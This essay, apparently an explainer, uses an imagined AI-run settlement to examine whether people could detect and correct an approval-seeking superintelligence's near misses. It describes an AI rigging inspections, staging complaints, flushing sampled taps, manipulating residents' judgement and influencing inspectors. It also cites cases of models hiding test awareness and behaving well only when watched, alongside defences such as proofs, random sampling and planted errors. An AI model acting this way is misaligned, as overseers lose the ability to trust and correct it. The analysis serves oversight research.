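In the last two rows, rigging means the AI makes a bad world pass as often as a good one would. If it can always do this, a pass is no evidence that the world is good, however thorough the inspection looks. A second independent inspection with different weaknesses would raise the 74% to about 90%, but one with the same weaknesses might add nothing. Whether anyone could build an inspection that a superintelligence couldn't influence is a separate question.

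With these numbers, open discontent would be evidence that the world was good. If there is a 5% chance that some people are clearly unhappy in a good world and a 1% chance in a failed one, seeing such people would raise the probability that the world was good to 83%. An AI that recognised this might arrange for a few people to complain so that a failed world looked good.

All these inputs are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on her starting estimate. If she had begun 90% sure that her world was good, seeing that everyone was content would have left her 90% sure. She has seen only one world, so she can't improve her starting estimate by counting how many worlds are good.

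A resident of a good world who made the same observations would also arrive at 49%. A suspicion that would arise in either world isn't knowledge, even when it is correct, because the resident hasn't detected anything. If the residents of 100 contented settlements all acted on this suspicion and switched off their AI, about 49 of the settlements would lose one that served them well.

The vague unease that Christiano describes could be evidence if it were more common in bad worlds. Suppose 10% of people feel uneasy in a good world and 20% in a proxy-satisfying one. A single resident who feels uneasy should lower her estimate that the world is good from 49% to about 32%, which is too small a change to settle the question. An honest count of all 1,000 residents would be far more informative, because it would find around 100 uneasy people in a good world and 200 in a proxy-satisfying one, provided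 that their unease didn't all come from the same rumour. But residents would have to be willing to report their unease, and someone would have to know how much is normal in a good world.

### Which near misses people would notice

People would be most likely to notice a near miss that hurt them quickly, in a way they already had a word for. If the AI's filters turned the water brown, the residents would complain within the day. Flattery as crude as GPT-4o's lasted only a few days. A customer discovers a false booking on arriving at the restaurant. If an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness made the residents depressed, they would tell it, at least until it learned to change their answers.

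It is less clear whether people would recognise harm from lead. They know about lead and can test for it, and illness would eventually give them a reason to, but by then the AI might have a convincing explanation ready and children might already have suffered permanent harm. It is also unclear whether they would notice an AI breaking things in order to repair them, because someone would have to think of the possibility and count the breakages. In both cases, a few stubborn people with their own instruments could expose the failure if others were willing to listen.

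People inside such a world would probably not notice slow changes in their own values, or a gradual loss of control across a system too large for anyone to understand. They might feel uneasy about either without being able to show that they were right. They would be even less likely to notice harm to beings that could not complain, if the AI kept those beings out of sight. If the AI's only failure was to keep people from a much better life that nobody had ever imagined, they would have nothing to notice and would keep giving it a 10.

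## What oversight could survive

Residents who realise that something is wrong still have to correct it. Residual oversight is whatever ability people keep to detect, judge and correct what an AI does, and it depends on five capacities. To deal with lead in their water, the settlement's residents would need all of them:

1. Getting evidence: someone tests the water, and the true figure reaches them.
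2. Judging it: they understand what the figure means and still care about it.
3. Expressing the judgement: they can give a low rating or complain to a neighbour without suffering for it.
4. Deciding together: they learn that others agree and settle on what to do.
5. Enforcing the decision: the AI replaces the pipes, or stops running if they vote to shut it down.

An off switch provides only the last of these. Suppose the residents have a switch that the AI can't disable, and they test it every month. After ten years of stories about cheerful endurance, they no longer mind lead in their water. They read an accurate report on it, discuss it freely and vote 980 to 20 to keep the AI. The switch still works, but hardly anyone wants to use it, so it protects them only from harms they would still object to, such as losing their water altogether.

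A better switch would add little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If each of the five capacities works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the residents correct a given problem 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If the AI reduces their chance of judging correctly to 10%, that rate drops to 6.6%. A perfect switch would raise it only to 7.3%, whereas restoring the chance of a correct judgement to 50% would raise it to 33%.

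People's judgement needs some support that the AI can't remove by persuasion. This could be the AI's dislike of manipulating people, evidence that stays the same whatever anyone believes, or observers the AI hasn't influenced.

### An AI that dislikes manipulating people

An AI might be averse to manipulating people, as most people are averse to drugging a friend to win an argument. Approval-directed agents avoid manipulation because their overseers would object to it, and the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to avoid it because it is still learning from people. An AI with this aversion would avoid manipulation even without those reasons, which would protect all five capacities at once.

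The aversion would have to outweigh what the AI gains from manipulation. Suppose again that honest service earns the settlement's AI a rating of 7 and manipulation earns it 9.5, with no risk of exposure. If the AI's aversion to manipulating people subtracts the equivalent of 3 points, manipulation is worth 6.5 and the AI stays honest. Then a drought lowers the rating for honest service to 6, and manipulation becomes the better choice. An aversion of fixed strength fails when things are going badly, which is when the residents most need the truth. An absolute prohibition wouldn't fail this way, but it would need a clear line where manipulation begins, and Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw one.

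The aversion would also have to cover what the AI builds. An AI averse only to manipulating people itself could leave the manipulation to another system or design a successor without the aversion.

Nobody knows whether training can produce a motive like this in a superintelligence. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) reviews research on the related problem of corrigibility and treats it as an open question whether a system that can resist correction can be made to accept it. The residents would also struggle to tell whether their AI had the right motive. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested usually kept its promises only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

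### Looking inside the model

Developers might learn more about an AI's motives by examining its internal state. In a language model, this state at any moment is a long list of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text. The method trains two copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of the information in them.

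The researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

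The training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on, but descriptions that are informative on average can mislead about the one thought that matters.

Developers increasingly need such tools because models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety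 within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even with a much better tool, the residents would still have to interpret the AI's thoughts. If it were thinking "they won't find the lead if I flush the taps first", anyone could see what was wrong. But "this will reassure them" could belong to an honest adviser or a deceptive one, because honest advisers also think about how people will react to what they say. A sincerely mistaken AI, like the superintelligent messiah, would have no hidden intention to find. And if developers trained the AI until its translated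 thoughts looked harmless, Goodhart's law suggests they might get thoughts that only look harmless when translated, instead of better motives.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Other evidence doesn't depend on the AI's motives. A formal proof shows by logic that a program has some property for every possible input, not just the ones tested. A proof checker goes through each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it then doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. The checker is a small program that programmers have also verified, so Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get a false proof past it. The checker could still reject a false argument that had convinced every resident of the settlement.

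Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

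The proofs concern programs called fuzz tests, which feed a library unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish without a crash or a memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could not have covered them all.

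The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it doesn't cover a faulty chip. It also covers only the properties that someone specified, and a program can finish normally and still give the wrong answer.

In the settlement, a proof could show that the vote-counting program reports the correct total for any set of ballots. That would protect the residents from a rigged count if they could confirm that the machine was running that program. The AI could also prove that its newsletter software never crashes, but that proof would not cover the stories about cheerful endurance that the software sends out. To prove that the residents were living well, someone would have to define living well in a language a proof checker could read.

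Persuasion can also affect the specification. If the AI writes a 10,000-line definition of safe water, the residents may accept it because they trust the AI's summary. If the definition is wrong, the checker will still accept any valid proof based on it.

### Physical measurements

A chemical test for lead gives the same result whether or not the person using it is content. A resident can learn to use one in an afternoon and doesn't need to understand the AI's motives.

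A small random sample can be enough. If 50 of the settlement's 1,000 taps deliver dangerous water, testing 60 taps at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The residents should choose the taps by rolling dice just before they take the samples, because an AI that knew the list in advance could flush those 60 taps and leave the rest alone.

A measurement can miss harms it wasn't designed to detect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their designers, including some that achieved a high score without doing the intended task. It gives the simple example of a cleaning robot that might hide things under tables because its goal is to minimise visible clutter. Similarly, an AI that had to keep lead levels low might switch to a cheaper pipe material that released some other poison, which a lead test wouldn't detect.

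Instruments also can't determine how much the residents should mind the lead. And there is no agreed way to measure the digital workers' welfare, so measurement helps least with them, although theirs is the suffering the ratings already miss.

### Standards written beforehand

A written standard can preserve a judgement that people might later lose. Before the residents hand the waterworks over to the AI, they could agree that the water must never contain more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and that the AI will lose control if lead exceeds that limit in two independent tests. No vote would be necessary, so it wouldn't matter if the residents had since stopped caring about lead.

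This depends on honest tests, an unaltered copy of the rule and people who are still willing to carry it out. The AI could persuade the residents to repeal the rule instead of altering it. The residents could make repeal harder by requiring two votes five years apart, but an AI that had ten years to influence their opinions could win both.

A rule that is hard to repeal also preserves the mistakes of the people who wrote it. If they set the limit too high because they didn't know how harmful lead was, their grandchildren will need to change it. The residents could allow a simple majority to make the limit stricter and require the long delay only for loosening it. That works for lead, where less is always better, but it is harder to apply to a rule about education or privacy, because people may disagree about which direction is stricter.

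The people who write standards cannot foresee every trick, just as the electricity company in Marklund and colleagues' example could not. Written standards are most useful against harms that people already understand, and they give little protection against harms nobody has thought of.

### Observers the AI hasn't influenced

For questions that need a person's judgement, the residents could turn to people outside the settlement. Inspectors from a town that doesn't use the AI could take their own water samples, read the original records and talk to residents in private. They might notice at once that nobody in the settlement minds being ill.

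Several observers are much better than one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of fooling each of three inspectors. If fooling one doesn't help it fool another, it fools all three only 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same briefing, which the AI wrote, the figure could be close to 30%. A resident would learn most about whether her world was good from inspectors who were independent in this sense.

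An AI that wanted approval would have a reason to influence the inspectors once their reports affected how residents voted. The inspectors with the least contact with the AI would be the safest, but they would also know the least about the settlement. They could test the water and find out whether people were free to leave, but they would have trouble judging a legal and banking system of a million interacting rules. The residents might also ignore them. A visitor who finds the settlement's contentment disturbing may have noticed a real loss, or may just be used to different customs.

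Other AI systems could follow more of the details. Christiano expected weaker AIs to recognise many attempts to corrupt a sensor. But a monitoring AI that learned from the same data as the first AI might miss the same things. If its developers also trained it on the residents' approval, it would learn to give only the warnings that residents like to hear, and might give none.

The residents could instead reward the watcher for reporting faults that they later confirm, which would give it a reason to find hidden lead and false repair logs. But it would gain nothing by reporting problems they couldn't understand, so it would have a reason to report only those that were easy to explain. Using several watchers from different developers would help catch mistakes that only one of them made, but they would all share this incentive.

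### How overseeing wears people down

Even independent observers get tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, weakens the abilities that overseers need. Users have to pursue their own goal, check the agent's work and foresee what could go wrong, while the agent produces information faster than they can read it. After approving many requests, they stop paying close attention. Even experienced programmers start to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

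In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem as an "irony of automation". The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, so operators are least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training on approval could turn tiredness into a loop. Suppose a committee of five residents reviews the AI's plans, and a careful review takes ten minutes. At 200 plans a day, each member has nearly seven hours of work. At 400, each would need more than 13 hours, so they begin to skim. The loop then runs as follows:

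1. Tired members approve plans that have a fluent, confident summary, including some that they would have questioned when they were alert.
2. The AI's developers treat the approvals as a sign of success and train on them.
3. The AI learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. The committee finds less to question and reads even less carefully, so its next approvals contain less information.

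Human feedback can be corrupted even if nobody intends it and the AI does not plan to deceive. Mitchell and colleagues write, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." They also describe a worse possibility, in which an agent learns where its overseers are unlikely to look and confines its misbehaviour to those places.

The loop is a proposal, and nobody has measured all of it in a working system. Some of its parts are supported by evidence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, people trusted flattering models more. Much of the evidence that overseers lose skills comes from self-reports, early studies of AI use and older research on automation.

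One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also think AI is changing too fast for people to adapt in time. Their reply is a good reason to expect oversight of agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it better.

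### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies and recommend combining them, since no single one is enough. Several would suit the settlement's committee:

- Judgements recorded first: members write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. The record also lets others check later how often they changed their minds.
- Planted errors: someone inserts known mistakes into the AI's work. If a reviewer misses them, it is time for a break or more training.
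- Signs of fatigue: the committee tracks whether members spend less time on each plan, ask fewer questions or disagree less often as plans get more complicated.
- Changes in the AI's style: an analyst checks whether the AI's summaries become more confident or easier to skim when reviewers are tired.
- Practice: members regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they still know how to run a waterworks.
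- Separate roles: nobody who benefits from a plan reviews it.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the committee misses. Suppose the committee catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If it also catches 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 of them, and it missed about 20.

This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. It could be far too optimistic if a superintelligence chose deceptions that reviewers wouldn't notice. People can also plant only mistakes they understand. And the AI might recognise that a planted error wasn't its own and point it out, which would make the reviewers seem more alert than they were.

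Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the figures are subject to Goodhart's law. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave a plan open on the screen without reading it. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying on AI too much. An AI that wanted approval would therefore have a reason to help the residents get rid of these safeguards, perhaps by agreeing with everyone who complained about them.

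Some of the remedies, such as breaks, rotations and audits, keep working after a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on it. But they only address tiredness and lost skill, so they won't stop a well-rested expert who has learned not to mind lead from approving contaminated water.

### Whether partial control can last

None of these supports is complete, so people who relied on them would have only partial control. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Carl Shulman called such intermediate scenarios "unstable" because he expected people either to use their AI to fix the remaining problems or to lose almost all control.

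Christiano didn't reply to that comment, but earlier in the exchange he had accepted that the in-between period could be brief. He thought it might still seem long to the people living through it, with some AIs helping to defend them from other AIs. In his median scenario, he expected people to avoid catastrophe altogether, so he was describing how a catastrophe would unfold if one occurred.

The commenter SoerenMind replied to Shulman. He agreed that the world would probably end up at one extreme or the other, but pointed out that a partly aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to improve alignment. The plan could work if people were able to check the AI's solutions, but he argued that in that case supervising the AI would already have been fairly easy.

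To see why checking matters so much, suppose that ten times a year, people choose between two changes to their AI, one that improves its alignment and one that worsens it. If they choose correctly 70% of the time, they make seven improvements and three mistakes. The AI becomes more honest with them, so they choose even better the next year. If persuasion has reduced their accuracy to 40%, they make four improvements and six mistakes, and their later choices get worse. When all the changes are equally important, the tipping point is 50%, and small differences on either side of it grow into the extremes that Shulman described.

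Control might be strong in some areas and weak in others, though. An AI that wants sincere approval will correct whatever its users notice and dislike, but it may neglect the rest. The residents could then have almost full control over the taste of their water and none over the digital workers, and they would probably think they had full control over both. This could last a long time because neither side would have a reason to change it.

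Shulman could also imagine a different lasting mixture, in which AI systems took over the United States and China, people in Japan kept control of their country, and all three states survived. People in Japan could then serve as outside observers, a role no one could fill if a single AI controlled the world. They would be much less useful if the other states' AIs could persuade them too.

### Authority over people who can't follow it

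Even if people kept partial control, they might have no good reason to accept the AI's authority. Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can supervise a central bank because its members can understand the inflation figures, question the governor and change the law. With a superintelligence, the relationship may be reversed, because the AI would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

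Rost considers a hypothetical superintelligence with limited authority and asks whether it could meet six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience under stress. Rost finds structural failures on four of them. Better institutions might fix two, by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are harder to fix. Citizens should be able to assess the reasons behind the power that governs them, which they can't do if they can't understand those reasons. And on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people who can't effectively contest a ruler's decisions are not free, however kindly the ruler treats them.

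Under the philosopher Joseph Raz's more favourable standard, an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record, as a patient can see whether a doctor's advice works. This could justify letting an AI run the waterworks as long as residents could tell whether they were healthy, but not once the AI had shaped how they judged their health.

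Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work separately begin to fail together. An election, a court and an audit office usually catch some of one another's mistakes. If none of them can understand what the AI is doing, the three together add much less protection than they would if they failed independently. The 59% chance that the residents correct a problem is probably too high, because it assumes that their five capacities fail independently.

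Rost's standard is demanding because a proposal fails if it misses any one of the six requirements, and Rost accepts that real institutions don't meet all of them perfectly. Rost also notes that research on controlling AI is moving fast, so some of the technical obstacles may be easier than they look. The argument shows why good results alone wouldn't settle whether people should obey such an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would harm anyone.

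### What people can do beforehand

Most of these supports are easier to set up before the AI has influenced anyone. Rost requires that people's power to override an AI not depend on abilities they don't have. A valve that two residents can close by hand meets that condition, but a shutdown procedure that only the AI can explain doesn't. The residents would also need to know how to run the waterworks without the AI. Otherwise, shutting it down would mean losing their water, and they might put up with a lot to avoid that.

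They could also make the AI's authority expire every year unless two-thirds of the residents, 667 of the 1,000, vote to renew it. Residents who have doubts but don't vote would then count against the AI, whereas they would help keep it in place if removing it took 501 votes. An AI that had won over nearly everyone would still win renewal easily.

When people's judgement might fail completely, the remaining option is to limit how bad the result can be. For AI design, the principle of "separation from hyperexistential risk" (the risk of an outcome worse than death) requires keeping a design so far from any that would produce such an outcome that no small error could turn one into the other. In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik suggests that people worried about near misses could do more good by promoting research on this kind of separation than by trying to increase or reduce alignment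 research overall.

He gives an everyday example of a design without that separation. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email warning Podesta about his password was genuine. The staff member who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into Podesta's account. A gibberish reply would have done no harm. A reply such as "this is a fraud, delete it" would have been safer, because no single typing error would have reversed its meaning.

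Some goals are also more dangerous than others when reversed. An AI meant to prevent suffering would try to cause it, while one that cared only about happiness would have little to destroy, because most possible futures contain only a small fraction of the happiness they could. Tomasik remarks, half-jokingly, that this may be the only good argument for the view that happiness matters and suffering doesn't. The drawback is that an AI that cared only about happiness would have no direct reason to prevent suffering when it worked correctly.

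An approval-seeking AI can do great harm without reversal, so it would need a different kind of separation. Its designers could try to build it never to create conscious minds and to gain nothing from newcomers' approval. It could still let lead into one town's water, but it would have no reason to fill a galaxy with easily pleased creatures, or with suffering workers to serve them. The restriction would have to be one of the AI's own goals, since a superintelligence might find a way around one that only its builders enforced. The restriction would also prevent the AI from creating happy minds, so people would have to decide beforehand how much possible good to give up for that protection.
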